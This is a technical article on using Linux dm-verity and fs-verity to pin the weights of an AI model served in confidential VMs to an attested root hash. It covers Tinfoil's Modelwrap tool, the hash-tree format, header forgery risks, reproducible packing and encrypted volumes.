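# dm-verity and fs-verity for serving AI model weights

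## Why a model on disk needs its own integrity check

dm-verity and fs-verity are features of the Linux kernel that check data against a tree of hashes as the kernel reads it from storage. dm-verity covers a whole read-only volume, and fs-verity covers single read-only files on a filesystem that otherwise accepts writes. If the stored bytes differ from the ones that went into the hashes, the read fails, and the program that asked for the data gets an error in place of the altered bytes. Google developed dm-verity to protect the operating system of its laptops, and Android phones followed. More recently Tinfoil, a company that runs open AI models on protected servers, put the same mechanism under the files that hold a model. A hash of 32 bytes then stands for hundreds of gigabytes, and a distant client can use it to find out which model a server is able to load.

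### Weight files

A trained language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a whitepaper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on running models inside protected hardware. A developer who publishes a model uploads the weights as files, often to the website Hugging Face, along with much smaller configuration files.

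A model's file size depends on how many weights it has and how many bits each one takes. Moonshot AI's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page lists 2.8 trillion parameters, which would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each. Developers often store weights at lower precision. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model with the same number of parameters, takes up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or roughly four and a half bits per weight. Most models are smaller. Tinfoil (2026) ran its benchmarks on Gemma 3 270M (549 megabytes), GPT-OSS-120B (183 gigabytes) and Kimi K2 (554 gigabytes).

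When a server starts, the model's weights are stored only on disk. The operating system boots, then launches an inference server, a program such as vLLM, which must copy the weights into the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) before it can answer requests. Until the copying is done, anyone who can modify the weight files on disk can change the model.

Such a change can be hard to notice from outside. A damaged program file often crashes, but a model with somewhat different weights usually keeps producing fluent text. A provider might serve a quantized copy, with each weight rounded to fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Tinfoil cites user reports that the same model scores differently at different providers, and adds that an accidental misconfiguration can also lower quality without anyone being told. Tinfoil sells a remedy, and scores can differ for innocent reasons,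 such as different sampling settings, but a client who sees only the answers has no good way to tell which cause is responsible.

### What the attestation report covers

Cloud providers mostly rent out virtual machines. The physical server and the software that manages its virtual machines make up the host, and each virtual machine is a guest. On ordinary hardware, the host can read and rewrite everything in a guest's memory. In a confidential virtual machine (CVM), the processor encrypts the guest's memory and prevents the host from reading or tampering with it. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX are two hardware technologies that do this.

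Protected memory is of little use to a client who cannot tell what software is running in it, so the processor also hashes the machine's initial contents as it starts. According to Tinfoil's documentation, the hash on its servers covers the boot firmware, which runs first, then the kernel and the small initial filesystem that the kernel starts from. It can also include the kernel command line, which contains settings passed to the kernel at boot. The resulting hash is called the launch measurement. On request, the hardware produces an attestation report, a signed statement that contains the measurement. Tinfoil's client software checks the signature against a root certificate from AMD, compares the measurement with the value published for that software release, and sends prompts only after both checks pass.

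The processor measures the machine only at launch and never measures the weights, which arrive later. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the protected program is a generic loader that contains nothing specific to any one model, so that it can serve many. If the measurement covered only that loader, a machine that loaded the published weights and one that loaded a cheaper copy would send identical reports with valid signatures.

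Measuring the expected hash of the weights at launch, along with the code that checks every later read against it, also closes the gap. The attestation report then shows that the machine cannot read any other bytes from the protected volume, even though it had not read any weights when it was measured. In Tinfoil's system, Modelwrap, dm-verity does this checking.

### What the host can do, and what it cannot

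How strict the comparison has to be depends on who might interfere. *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, by Reshetova and Bilbao, describes the assumptions kernel developers make for confidential virtual machines. Linux has traditionally defended itself against programs running on the same system, attackers on the network or at a USB port, and anyone who alters a disk while the machine is off. Confidential computing adds the host to the list of possible attackers. Even a host that is not malicious is a risk because its software is large and offers many ways in, and a guest that does not depend on it has less to trust. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume an attacker who fully controls the storage buckets that hold the weights and every machine outside the protected environment.

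The host supplies the guest's disk, so it decides what data each read returns and can answer the same request differently each time. Reshetova and Bilbao list attacks on the confidentiality, integrity and freshness of data passing between guest and device. If a script in the guest hashes all the weight files, finds them correct and starts an inference server that reads them again, a hostile host can return the true files to the script and other files to the server. It can also alter a few blocks in the middle of a 500-gigabyte read, or substitute an older, once genuine version of the model. Checking the files once before loading them is therefore not enough, because the check has to apply to the same bytes that the server uses.

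The guest does trust the processor and its protection of the guest's memory and registers. Reshetova and Bilbao assume that these protections are present and intact. The guest also trusts the software that the launch measurement covers, but only once someone has checked the report, because the host loads the firmware, the kernel and the command line into the guest. If a model runs on GPUs, they have to be trustworthy too. Tinfoil's machines check at boot that each GPU is in its confidential mode, and stop booting if the check fails.

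The host can always deny service by withholding the disk, withholding processor time from the guest or returning garbage for every read. Reshetova and Bilbao leave such attacks out of their threat model. A hash check turns the garbage into a read error, so the model fails to load rather than running with corrupted weights. Of the three kinds of attack on data, the check stops violations of integrity. It also stops stale data within a volume, because a block from last month's model does not match this month's hash. It does not protect confidentiality, so an owner who wants to keep the weights secret must also encrypt them. Tinfoil suggests using dm-crypt, the kernel's disk encryption.

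### Hashes, block devices and the page cache

A cryptographic hash function turns any amount of data into a short, fixed-length value, which is 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. The same data always gives the same hash, changing one bit gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash. Two parties who hold the same hash can therefore use it to identify the data.

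With a single hash over a large file, a program has to read the whole file before it can trust any part of it. A hash tree, or Merkle tree, avoids this by splitting the data into small blocks, hashing each one, and then repeatedly hashing groups of hashes until only one, the root hash, remains. To check a block, the kernel needs only that block and the hashes between it and the root. Android's *Implement dm-verity* explains that only the root hash has to come from a trusted source. The data and the rest of the tree can sit on an untrusted disk.

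The blocks of the tree correspond to the way Linux represents a disk, which is as a block device, a numbered sequence of equal-sized blocks. A filesystem sits on top and records which blocks belong to which file. Between the two, Linux can insert the device mapper, a layer that presents a virtual block device and passes each request on to a real one, doing some processing along the way. dm-verity is one of the device mapper's processing options, which the kernel calls "targets". The virtual device appears as an ordinary read-only disk to the filesystem and to vLLM, so vLLM needs no modification. fs-verity works one level higher, inside the filesystem, where each file can have its own tree. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *fs-verity* page, ext4, f2fs and btrfs support it.

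Linux keeps recently read file data in spare memory, called the page cache, and serves later reads of the same data from there. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *dm-verity* page, the hash is computed when data is first read into this cache, so repeated reads do not normally trigger repeated checks. This is safe on a confidential virtual machine because the page cache is in the guest's protected memory, where the host cannot alter data that has already been checked. If the kernel runs short of memory and drops the data, the next read goes back to the disk and the data is checked again, since the disk could return something different. The fs-verity documentation gives the same reason for checking data every time it enters memory, although the threat it describes is malicious firmware inside the disk. From the guest's side, such a disk behaves like one supplied by a malicious host.

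### From laptops to model weights

dm-verity began in Chromium OS, Google's laptop operating system. Its design document, *Verified Boot*, has the firmware verify the kernel before starting it, and the team wanted to extend that protection to the system's files. Hashing the whole system partition in advance would have added at least five seconds to a netbook's boot, which they considered untenable. The partition held about 75 megabytes, or some 19,200 blocks of 4 kilobytes, and each hash took between 0.2 and 0.5 milliseconds. They decided instead to check each block when it was read. Google's engineers offered the code to the Linux project, and Baines (2012) posted a fifth revision, *dm: verity target*, on 1 March 2012. Later that month, Kergon (2012) included dm-verity in *device-mapper updates for 3.4*, which credited the commit to Mikulas Patocka, one of the device-mapper developers. Android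 has supported dm-verity since version 4.4, though according to its overview of verified boot, it still hashes small partitions whole and uses a hash tree only for large ones. fs-verity followed seven years after dm-verity. In the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'fsverity-for-linus'*, Eric Biggers described it as similar hashing for individual read-only files and said two Android projects planned to use it. An automated reply on the Linux kernel mailing list (2019) confirmed on 19 September that it had been merged for Linux 5.4.

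Tinfoil argues that the method suits AI weights because they resemble an operating-system image. Both are large, read-only while in use, and have to be exactly right. A fixed root hash is possible only because the weights are read-only, since any legitimate write would change the hash. Exactness matters, if anything, more for weights than for an operating system, because a model can degrade without obvious signs.

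Checking on demand saved work for ChromeOS because a laptop reads only some of its system files during boot, and blocks that nobody reads are never checked. An inference server generally reads the whole model, so it can skip little of this work, and Kimi K2's files are more than seven thousand times the size of that early ChromeOS partition. On-demand checking is still worth having for weights because it leaves a hostile host no time to swap the data between the check and the use.

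ChromeOS also differed in the attacker it defended against and in who needed the assurance. Its designers worried about an intruder who had altered the disk and wanted the change to survive a restart. They accepted that a determined attacker with physical access would succeed, and they did not plan to let anyone inspect a laptop's boot state remotely, so the assurance was for the person using the laptop. With a confidential virtual machine, the person who needs the assurance is remote and receives an attestation report that includes the root hash, either directly or through another measured value.

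A client who sends prompts to a provider wants to know whether the provider is running the promised model, unaltered. If the model is public, the client, or anyone the client trusts, can download the same files, compute the root hash and compare it with the attested one. If the model is private, the client can't download the files but can still check that the root hash hasn't changed since last week. An unchanged hash rules out a silent swap of the weights during that time, but it doesn't show which model it was to begin with.

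An operator who rents servers, or a company that deploys its fine-tuned model on somebody else's machines, worries instead that someone with access to the storage might replace or alter the weights. The kernel stops any block that fails the check from reaching the inference server, whether or not a client looks at a report. The owner still needs the report to confirm that dm-verity is on and has the right root hash, because otherwise the only evidence comes from the host.

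## How dm-verity turns a volume into one root hash

Anyone with a copy of a volume can compute its root hash, because the procedure is exactly specified. The usual tool is veritysetup, a command-line program from cryptsetup, the Linux disk-encryption project. An operator runs it once, before the volume goes to any server. Veritysetup reads the whole volume, writes the hash tree and prints the root hash. The kernel repeats parts of this calculation when it checks a read, so it must use the same format as veritysetup.

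The Linux kernel documentation lists two versions of that format. Chromium OS started with version 0. Version 1 is the current one, and Modelwrap uses it.

### From data blocks to the root

veritysetup treats the volume as a row of data blocks of 4,096 bytes each. It puts a short string of bytes, the salt, in front of each block and runs the two together through SHA-256, which gives a 32-byte digest. With ‖ for joining two strings end to end:

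digest = SHA-256(salt ‖ block)

In version 0, the salt goes after the block. A 4,096-byte hash block holds 128 digests of 32 bytes each. veritysetup packs the digests into hash blocks in the order of their data blocks and fills any space left in the last hash block with zeros. These hash blocks are the bottom level of the tree.

veritysetup builds the next level the same way, salting and hashing each hash block and packing the new digests 128 to a block. *verity* (2025), a separate implementation in Go, also describes the tree as layers in which one layer's hash blocks are the next layer's data. The process stops when a level has only one block, the root block. The root hash is the salted hash of that block, so it is not itself part of the tree.

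The salt, which is not secret, makes the digests specific to one volume, so an attacker who prepared colliding blocks for one salt could not reuse them against volumes with other salts. Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026), the documentation for Modelwrap's code, defines the salt as the SHA-256 hash of the model's name and revision. Anyone who rebuilds the volume therefore gets the same salt, whereas a random salt would give a different root hash on every build. In *dm verity target.c* (Patocka, 2012), the kernel feeds the salt into SHA-256 once, saves the intermediate state and starts hashing each block from there, so the salt takes almost no time to process.

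### How large the tree is

For a volume of N data blocks, the bottom level has

n(0) = ceil(N / 128)

hash blocks, where "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. Each further level has

n(i+1) = ceil(n(i) / 128)

until a level has one block. Apart from the rounding, the total is N × (1/128 + 1/128² + 1/128³ + …), which adds up to N/127. The tree therefore takes about 0.79% of the size of the data, however large the model is.

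The kernel and veritysetup both calculate the level sizes from N instead of reading them from the disk. Google's *verity hash*, a copy of veritysetup's hashing code, uses the same formula as the kernel. In June 2013 Patocka corrected the kernel and veritysetup because they miscalculated one level for certain volumes, such as one with 16,385 blocks. Two levels can cover at most 128 × 128 = 16,384 blocks, so that volume is the smallest that needs a third.

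Tinfoil's customer guide, *Model weights*, includes a full-sized example, the configuration for Google's Gemma 4 31B. Its `mpk` setting joins three values with underscores: the root hash, which begins with 0900ca6b; the size of the data area in bytes, 62578683904; and an identifier that isn't used in the hashing. The data area holds the model's files in EROFS, a read-only Linux filesystem. At 4,096 bytes per block, it has exactly 15,277,999 data blocks, and the recurrence gives four levels.

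| Level | Digests stored | Hash blocks | Digests in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (bottom) | 15,277,999 | 119,360 | 47 |
| 1 | 119,360 | 933 | 64 |
| 2 | 933 | 8 | 37 |
| 3 (root block) | 8 | 1 | 8 |

That makes 120,302 hash blocks, or about 493 megabytes, which is 0.79% of the 62.6 gigabytes of data. The bottom level takes up 489 megabytes of that. Four levels can cover about 1.1 terabytes of data, so Gemma and Kimi K2 both need four, while the larger Kimi K3 would need five.

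Introductions to Merkle trees usually show hashes joined in pairs. Tinfoil's explanation of Modelwrap also begins with pairs, but later gives the tree's arity, the number of branches at each node, as 128. A binary tree over the Gemma volume would have 24 levels above the digests of the data blocks and take about 980 megabytes to store in full, twice as much as dm-verity's tree.

Hashing in pairs does have the advantage of shorter proofs. Proving that a block belongs to a binary tree of this size takes 24 digests, or 768 bytes, while dm-verity needs four whole hash blocks, or 16 kilobytes. Shorter proofs help a system that sends them over a network, but a kernel that reads from a disk in 4-kilobyte blocks would gain little from them and might have to fetch digests from many different places.

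### One changed byte

Suppose someone changes byte 40,000,000,000 of the Gemma volume, counting from zero. Each data block holds 4,096 bytes, so this is the first byte of data block 9,765,625. To find the block's digest, divide the block number by 128. The quotient is the number of the hash block that holds the digest, and the remainder is the slot inside it. Dividing each quotient by 128 in the same way gives the position of the affected digest at the next level up.

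The data block's digest is stored in slot 121 of hash block 76,293 on level 0. When that digest changes, so does the digest of hash block 76,293, which is stored in slot 5 of block 596 on level 1. The digest of block 596 is stored in slot 84 of block 4 on level 2, and the digest of block 4 is stored in slot 4 of the root block. Each of these blocks therefore changes, and so does the root hash. The other 120,298 hash blocks stay the same.

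An attacker who controls the disk can recompute the hashes too. Five hash computations give the four new hash blocks and the new root hash, and once the attacker writes the new hash blocks to the disk, the data and the tree agree again. The guest can detect the change only by comparing the new root hash with the original, which it gets from somewhere other than the disk.

### What the kernel needs to know

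To open a protected volume, a program in the guest gives the device mapper a line of text called a table. The table contains the range of the virtual disk in 512-byte sectors, the word "verity", and ten parameters, in that order. For the Gemma volume, the range starts at 0 and is 122,223,992 sectors long.

| Parameter | Value for the Gemma volume | What it sets |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 1 | Format, including the side on which the salt goes |
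| Data device | The disk from the host | Where the kernel reads the data blocks |
| Hash device | The same disk | Where the kernel reads the tree |
| Data block size | 4,096 | Bytes covered by one digest on the bottom level |
| Hash block size | 4,096 | Bytes in each block of the tree |
| Number of data blocks | 15,277,999 | End of the volume and number of levels |
| Hash start block | 15,278,000 | Position of the root block on the hash device |
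| Algorithm | sha256 | Hash function |
| Digest | 0900ca6b… | Root hash |
| Salt | SHA-256 of the model's name and revision | Bytes hashed before each block |

The tree starts with the root block, and the lower levels follow in order. On this volume, level 2 starts at block 15,278,001, level 1 at 15,278,009 and level 0 at 15,278,942.

The data device and the hash device don't need to be trusted, as long as the root hash is. According to the Linux kernel documentation, "there is no other authenticity beyond this point." A correct root hash is not enough by itself, however, because it does not record the volume's size.

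The guest needs to get the volume's size from a trusted source, because dm-verity hashes its own hash blocks in exactly the same way as data blocks. Level 0 of the tree has 119,360 hash blocks. If a hostile host could persuade the guest that the volume had 119,360 data blocks, the kernel would compute a tree of three levels, with 933, 8 and 1 blocks. These are the top three levels of the real tree, in their real positions, so the host could return the level 0 hash blocks as data and every check would pass against the correct root hash. The guest would then have accepted 489 megabytes of digests in place of a model. The digests do not form a filesystem, so the likely result is a failed boot rather than a forged model. fs-verity includes the file's size in its file digest, a hash that also covers the root hash.

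A weak hash algorithm would let an attacker construct a different block with the right digest. The kernel narrows the choice of algorithm by rejecting a root hash of the wrong length, so nobody can pair Gemma's 32-byte root hash with SHA-1, which produces 20-byte digests. A wrong salt or block size would normally just make the checks fail, but letting an attacker choose them adds some freedom to the search for a collision and doesn't benefit the guest.

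A false tree offset does the least harm on its own. It makes the kernel read the tree from a different part of the disk, but the host can already put any bytes there, and they must still match the root hash. In Modelwrap, the offset needs the same protection as the size because the guest calculates both from one number.

The optional settings that can follow the ten parameters also need protection. With `ignore_corruption`, the kernel logs a block that fails its check but still returns it. An attacker who could add this setting to the table would not need to forge any hashes to get the kernel to return altered blocks.

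### The header on the disk

To save users from typing all these values, veritysetup normally stores most of them on the disk, in a 512-byte header called the superblock, just before the tree. According to cryptsetup's *verity.c* (2012), the superblock contains a fixed marker, two version numbers, an identifier, the name of the algorithm, both block sizes, the number of data blocks and the salt. It has no root hash, checksum or signature, and the root hash does not cover it because it is not part of the data or the tree.

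The kernel never reads this header. According to the Linux kernel documentation, a program outside the kernel is responsible for verifying the header's integrity. When veritysetup opens a volume normally, cryptsetup's code reads the header from the disk and copies its values into the kernel's table. It first checks that the marker is present, that it supports the version, block sizes and algorithm, and that the salt is no longer than 256 bytes. These checks catch damage and unsupported formats, but a forged header passes them easily. A host could write 119,360 into the field for the number of data blocks and carry out the substitution above. Cryptsetup's *veritysetup* manual page warns that the root hash must be trusted but has no such warning about the header.

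The code that reads the header could also have a bug. It handles bytes chosen by the host before the kernel has checked anything, and it runs with enough privilege to set up disks. The code is short and checks the length of the salt, so the risk is probably small, but a confidential virtual machine does not need to take it.

LUKS2, a related format in which Linux usually stores encrypted disks, has an unprotected header that names the cipher. In *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits describes a resulting flaw that it found in eight confidential-computing systems. An attacker with write access to the disk could replace the cipher's name with that of a null cipher, which returns data unchanged. The confidential virtual machine would then open the disk without an error and write its secrets to it unencrypted. The maintainers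 of cryptsetup replied that LUKS is not intended to provide integrity in this setting.

A forged dm-verity header can do less damage than a forged LUKS2 header, because it has no field that turns the checks off and the root hash comes from elsewhere. Trusting either one is still a mistake, because it lets an untrusted disk describe how to protect itself. For LUKS2, Trail of Bits advises copying the header into protected memory before validating it, since a host could otherwise supply one header for the check and another for use. The solution for dm-verity is simpler because it can work without the header.

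### How Modelwrap avoids the header

Modelwrap has done so since version 0.2.1, which Tinfoil published on 17 July 2026. The guest gets the root hash and the data area's size from the `mpk` value in its configuration file, and computes the salt from the model's name and revision in the same file. The format version, the algorithm and the two block sizes are constants in the code. Tinfoil's machines compare the configuration file with a hash in the measured kernel command line, so the attestation report indirectly covers all these values.

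The guest then opens the volume with veritysetup's `--no-superblock` option, which requires the caller to supply the same settings that the builder used. Modelwrap's packing program still writes a header, which takes up one block between the data and the tree, but nothing reads it. When cryptsetup uses a header, it starts at the end of the data and skips to the next block to find the tree, but with `--no-superblock` it looks for the tree at exactly the offset given. For Gemma, the guest must therefore give an offset of 62,578,688,000 bytes, which is 4,096 more than the number in the configuration. With the smaller number, the kernel would treat the unused header as the root block, and reads would fail.

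Tinfoil's documentation for version 0.2.0, from 10 June, already has the constants but not the functions that derive the salt and the size, so machines running that version presumably read the salt and the size from the header.

### Why different data cannot pass

With the root hash and the parameters fixed, suppose that the host returns a false version of data block 9,765,625 and the kernel accepts it. The false block's digest must then equal the one in slot 121 of hash block 76,293, which the host also returned. If that hash block is genuine, the false and genuine data blocks have the same salted SHA-256 hash. If it is false, its own digest must match the one in block 596, one level up, which may also be genuine or false. The same reasoning applies at each level up to the root block, whose digest must match the root hash, which the host does not control. Somewhere on the path, a false block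 and the genuine one must therefore have the same digest.

How hard it is to find a different input with the same hash depends on who made the original volume. An attacker who had no part in making it must match the hash of one of its existing blocks, which is called finding a second preimage. For SHA-256, the best general method is to try inputs at random, which takes about 2²⁵⁶ attempts for a given block. A dishonest publisher has an easier task, because they can choose both versions in advance and release only one. They need a collision, meaning any two inputs with the same hash, which takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find, still far more than any computer can make.

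dm-verity also detects genuine data in the wrong place. The kernel uses a block's number to find its expected digest, so if a host swaps two blocks of weights, both fail verification unless they are identical. The number of data blocks is fixed, so the hash tree always has the same number of levels and the kernel cannot mistake a hash block for data.

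## Building a reproducible volume from a model's files

Publishers upload open models as files, but dm-verity works on volumes, so someone has to pack the files into a volume. A client who wants to check the root hash has to repeat the packing and get exactly the same bytes. Tinfoil's open-source tool Modelwrap is designed to make that possible.

### From repository to package

An operator starts Modelwrap with the name of a Hugging Face repository and a commit, such as `google/gemma-4-31B-it@419b2efe…`. Hugging Face keeps models in Git, a version-control system in which a commit records the state of every file in a repository at one point in time. The name alone is ambiguous because the publisher can upload new files under it at any time.

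The commit's ID is a hash that covers every file in the repository. For a very large file, Git stores only a small pointer containing the file's SHA-256 hash, so the commit ID also determines the weights. The page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b/metal/model.bin*, for example, shows a 136-byte pointer for a file of 65.2 gigabytes. Git's commit IDs use SHA-1, an older and weaker hash function, but the root hash doesn't rely on it, so two people who received different files for the same commit would compute different root hashes.

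Modelwrap downloads the files and compares them with Hugging Face's checksums, which catches damaged downloads. The checksums come from the same website as the files, so an attacker who compromised Hugging Face could supply altered files with matching checksums. If only Tinfoil received the altered files, an outsider who rebuilt the volume would get a different root hash, which would expose the change. Rebuilding wouldn't detect files that were altered for everyone, because every rebuild would produce the same root hash.

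Modelwrap then puts the files into a standard directory layout, and `mkfs.erofs` writes them into an EROFS image, a single file that contains a whole filesystem. Next, `veritysetup` computes the hash tree. Its `--hash-offset` option lets it store the tree after the data on the same device or in the same file, according to Debian's *veritysetup.8.adoc*, the manual for the version that Modelwrap uses. The finished `.mpk` package contains the EROFS image, one block for the unused header, and the hash tree.

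An `.info` file next to the package holds the artifact reference, which is made up of the root hash, data size and identifier. An operator copies this reference into the `mpk` setting. Tinfoil can also do the packing as a job in its web dashboard, which returns the reference and the repository's name and commit.

### Why the bytes have to match

Root hashes don't show how two volumes differ. If an outsider's volume differs from Tinfoil's in a single timestamp, the two root hashes look as unrelated as those of two different models, so the outsider can't tell a harmless difference from swapped weights. They could compare the files in Tinfoil's package with the originals, but Tinfoil would have to give them a copy of the package. If the build is reproducible, they need only the public files and the tool.

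A build is reproducible if the same source, environment and instructions always give the same output, bit for bit. Dangerzone's *Reproducing the reproducible images* (2026) describes a reproducible image for the container, an isolated package of software, in which Dangerzone processes untrusted documents. Dangerzone's developers don't want to trust the registries that distribute the image, so they sign it and also make it reproducible, which lets others check it against the source. Tinfoil's clients have the same reason to want a rebuild, but they don't all have to do one, because anyone who gets a different root hash can publish the result for others to repeat.

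A matching rebuild doesn't rule out a fault in the tool that both sides used. If someone had tampered with Modelwrap so that it altered a few weights while packing, Tinfoil and the outsider would compute the same wrong root hash. The outsider can check for this by mounting the volume they built and comparing its files with the download, which is simple because the volume contains only the model's files.

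### What would otherwise differ

Reproducible Builds' *System images*, a guide to making disk images repeatable, lists timestamps and automatically generated identifiers among the usual problems. Another is mounting a newly created filesystem and then modifying it, because ext4 assigns its internal file records in an undefined order. EROFS avoids this problem because `mkfs.erofs` writes the whole image at once. According to Debian's *README* for the EROFS tools, a given version of the program always produces the same image from the same input and options if the timestamps and filesystem identifier are also the same.

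| What can vary | Why two builds would differ | What fixes it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's files | The publisher uploads a new version | The commit in Modelwrap's input |
| File order and layout | Machines store and list a folder differently | Normalised directory layout |
| Timestamps | Each download happens at a different time | One constant time for all files |
| Owners and extra attributes | They depend on the user and system that ran the build | Constant owner, attributes left out |
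| EROFS identifier | It can change from build to build | A fixed or empty value |
| dm-verity salt | veritysetup picks a random one | SHA-256 of the model's name and revision |
| dm-verity identifier | veritysetup generates a new one | A value derived from the name and revision |
| Tool versions | A new release may arrange bytes differently | Pinned container and packages |

Debian's *mkfs.erofs* manual page describes options for setting the timestamp, owner, attributes and identifier. The Go package *verity* uses such options to give every image the same timestamp, clear the identifier and leave out extended attributes, which are labels that an operating system attaches to files. Modelwrap has to keep the same details constant, or its root hashes would differ between builds of the same files.

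The dm-verity identifier is in the header, so it affects the `.mpk` file and the artifact reference but not the root hash. According to Debian's manual, veritysetup generates a new identifier unless the caller supplies one. Modelwrap supplies a version 5 UUID, a standard identifier computed by hashing a name. In Gemma's identifier, 59fe9787-ed93-577a-9fd9-a7804c932a11, the 5 at the start of the third group indicates the version.

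Setting the same options does not always make a build reproducible. Ivanov (2021), in *Question about mkfs.erofs and reproducible builds*, reported that the same folder gave different EROFS images even with a fixed timestamp and identifier. Removing any files whose names began with a dot from the top of the `etc` folder stopped the problem. He later wrote on the EROFS developers' mailing list that a development version of the tools had fixed it. Gao (2025), in *[PATCH] erofs-utils*, corrected another bug, in which an internal record that holds fragments of files did not get the fixed timestamp. Such bugs make a build unpredictable, and fixing them can change its output, so a rebuild needs the same version of the tools as the original.

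Modelwrap runs its packing tools in a container that it identifies by hash, and each release has its container's hash built in. The container's packages come from a dated snapshot of Debian's archive, including erofs-utils 1.8.6-1 and cryptsetup 2.7.5-2. An operator can skip the container with `--local`, but Tinfoil warns that the volume's bytes then depend on the tools installed on that machine.

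Tinfoil can't keep the same tools forever, so it assigns a number, called a pack schema, to each frozen specification of the file layout and filesystem tools. The configuration file can record each package's schema, so that someone rebuilding an old package knows which specification to use. A missing number means schema 1. The guest doesn't need the number, because every schema has the same dm-verity settings and the root hash already determines which bytes the guest accepts.

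Reproducible builds also make it easier to verify that a change of tool doesn't affect the output, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Reproducible builds*. Before updating erofs-utils, Tinfoil could pack a few models with the old and new versions and compare the root hashes. If any model's hashes differed, the update would need a new schema.

A rebuild also depends on services that Tinfoil doesn't control. If the publisher deletes the repository, only people who kept a copy of the files can repeat the build. If the publisher restricts access, an outsider needs permission to download the files.

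### Same weights, different root hash

Tinfoil's customer guide lists the Hugging Face revision and the pack schema as inputs to the root hash. The repository's name also affects the hash, because Modelwrap includes it in the salt. An identical copy of a model under another account therefore gets a different root hash. The short `name` in the configuration file is only a local label and doesn't affect the hash.

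A new commit also changes the salt, even if the publisher only corrected the description. For example, the latest of the 17 commits in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b* repository was at one point an update to the README file. Packing that commit instead of the previous one would have changed the root hash but not the weights.

Changing the schema normally changes the root hash because the bytes are arranged differently. Tinfoil's guide prints the same root hash for Gemma with schema 1 and schema 2, but the second example is probably only there to show where the schema number goes.

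Two volumes with the same root hash hold the same bytes, but a mismatch doesn't show what differs. To check whether two repositories contain the same weights, a client can compare the SHA-256 hashes that Hugging Face shows for the large files. This works only if both publishers split the weights into files the same way.

The root hash also covers the package's smaller files, several of which affect the model's answers. In OpenAI's repository, `tokenizer.json` determines how text is split into tokens, `config.json` describes the model's architecture, and `chat_template.jinja` turns a conversation into the text that the model receives. OpenAI has revised the template since release, and in another commit it changed `generation_config.json` so that an additional token ends the model's output. A host that could edit the template might insert a hidden instruction into every conversation without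 changing the weights. If the template is inside the protected volume, such an edit causes a read error.

### Why GPT-OSS-120B takes up 183 gigabytes

In Tinfoil's benchmark, GPT-OSS-120B measures 183 gigabytes, nearly three times the size of its weights. The repository's top level has 15 weight files totaling about 65.3 gigabytes. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b / original* folder has another seven, totaling 65.2 gigabytes, and the `metal` folder has the single 65.2-gigabyte file mentioned above. OpenAI's page gives a total of 196 gigabytes.

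The remaining difference comes from the unit. A size of 196 gigabytes is about 182.5 gibibytes (units of 2³⁰ bytes), which many programs also label "GB". Modelwrap evidently packed the whole repository, including three copies of the weights in different file formats. The `metal` copy is for Apple's graphics processors, which Tinfoil's servers don't have.

vLLM normally loads only the files at the top level. The kernel never reads or checks the other two copies, so they don't slow down loading, but they occupy about 130 gigabytes of disk and take time to pack. An operator could delete them and pack the remaining folder with Modelwrap's `--model-dir` option. Outsiders would then need to know which files to delete before rebuilding, and the root hash would no longer follow from the repository and commit alone.

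### Models that the client cannot download

The `--model-dir` option is mainly for private models. These may have no Hugging Face commit, so Modelwrap hashes the folder's contents and uses the hash as the revision. If the operator gives no name, Modelwrap uses the folder's name. It then derives the salt and identifiers from the name and revision as before.

A client who tested a private model in March can still rely on the results in June if the attested root hash is the same, because an unchanged hash rules out a swap of the weights. The owner could also show the weights to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would build the volume and publish its root hash so that clients could check that they were using the audited model. If the hash changes, clients can't tell whether the owner retrained the model or only fixed a typo in a configuration file.

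The artifact reference includes the size of the packed files, from which an outsider can estimate the number of weights. The root hash also lets an outsider test a guess about which files were packed. Suppose a company sells access to a model it claims as its own, and someone suspects that it is an unmodified public one. The salt isn't secret, so they can pack the public files under the company's name and revision and compare the root hashes. A match would confirm the suspicion, but the company could prevent one by changing a single byte.

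### The encrypted volume

Modelwrap has an encrypted format, `.emwp`, for owners who want to hide the weights from the host. The owner has to pack the files on their own machine, because the dashboard's packing job downloads the files to one of Tinfoil's hosts. Modelwrap writes the `.emwp` file in addition to the ordinary `.mpk`, so the owner must upload only the encrypted one.

Modelwrap builds the EROFS image and its hash tree as usual, then encrypts both and writes the result to the only partition of a disk image. In the guest, dm-crypt decrypts each block read from the disk, and dm-verity checks the decrypted block against the hash tree before EROFS receives it.

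The cipher is AES-XTS, a common choice for disks. It divides the disk into sectors, here of 4,096 bytes, and each sector into blocks of 16 bytes. Its 512-bit key consists of two halves, K1 and K2. For block j of sector s, with plaintext P, the ciphertext C is

T = AES(K2, s) × αʲ

C = AES(K1, P ⊕ T) ⊕ T

where ⊕ combines two values bit by bit with exclusive-or, and α is a constant in a special arithmetic on 128-bit values. T depends on the block's position, so equal plaintext in two places gives different ciphertext.

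The ciphertext is exactly as long as the plaintext, so there is no room for a checksum, and decryption never fails, even on altered ciphertext. If the host changes one bit, the corresponding 16 bytes of plaintext (eight weights at 16 bits each) become random, and the rest of the sector stays intact. The host can't choose the new values, but if it knows the model's architecture and file layout, it can work out which layer it is damaging. With encryption alone, an inference server would load the damaged weights without an error, but the hash tree makes the read fail.

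Putting the tree inside the encryption has two advantages. The root hash is computed from the unencrypted data, so it stays the same if the owner encrypts the volume again with a new key. The host also can't see the digests. If it could, and fine-tuning had left some whole blocks unchanged, it might identify the public model a fine-tuned model came from by hashing blocks of public models with the same salt and looking for matches.

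Each encrypted volume has its own key, which Tinfoil's code derives from a 64-byte master key with HKDF, a standard key-derivation function:

key = HKDF-SHA256(master key, salt = root hash and identifier, label = "tinfoil/emwp/dm-crypt-key/v1")

If two versions of a model were encrypted with the same key, identical blocks at the same position would have identical ciphertext, and the host could see which parts of the model had changed. With separate keys, the ciphertexts look unrelated, and someone who obtains the key to one volume can't use it to decrypt another.

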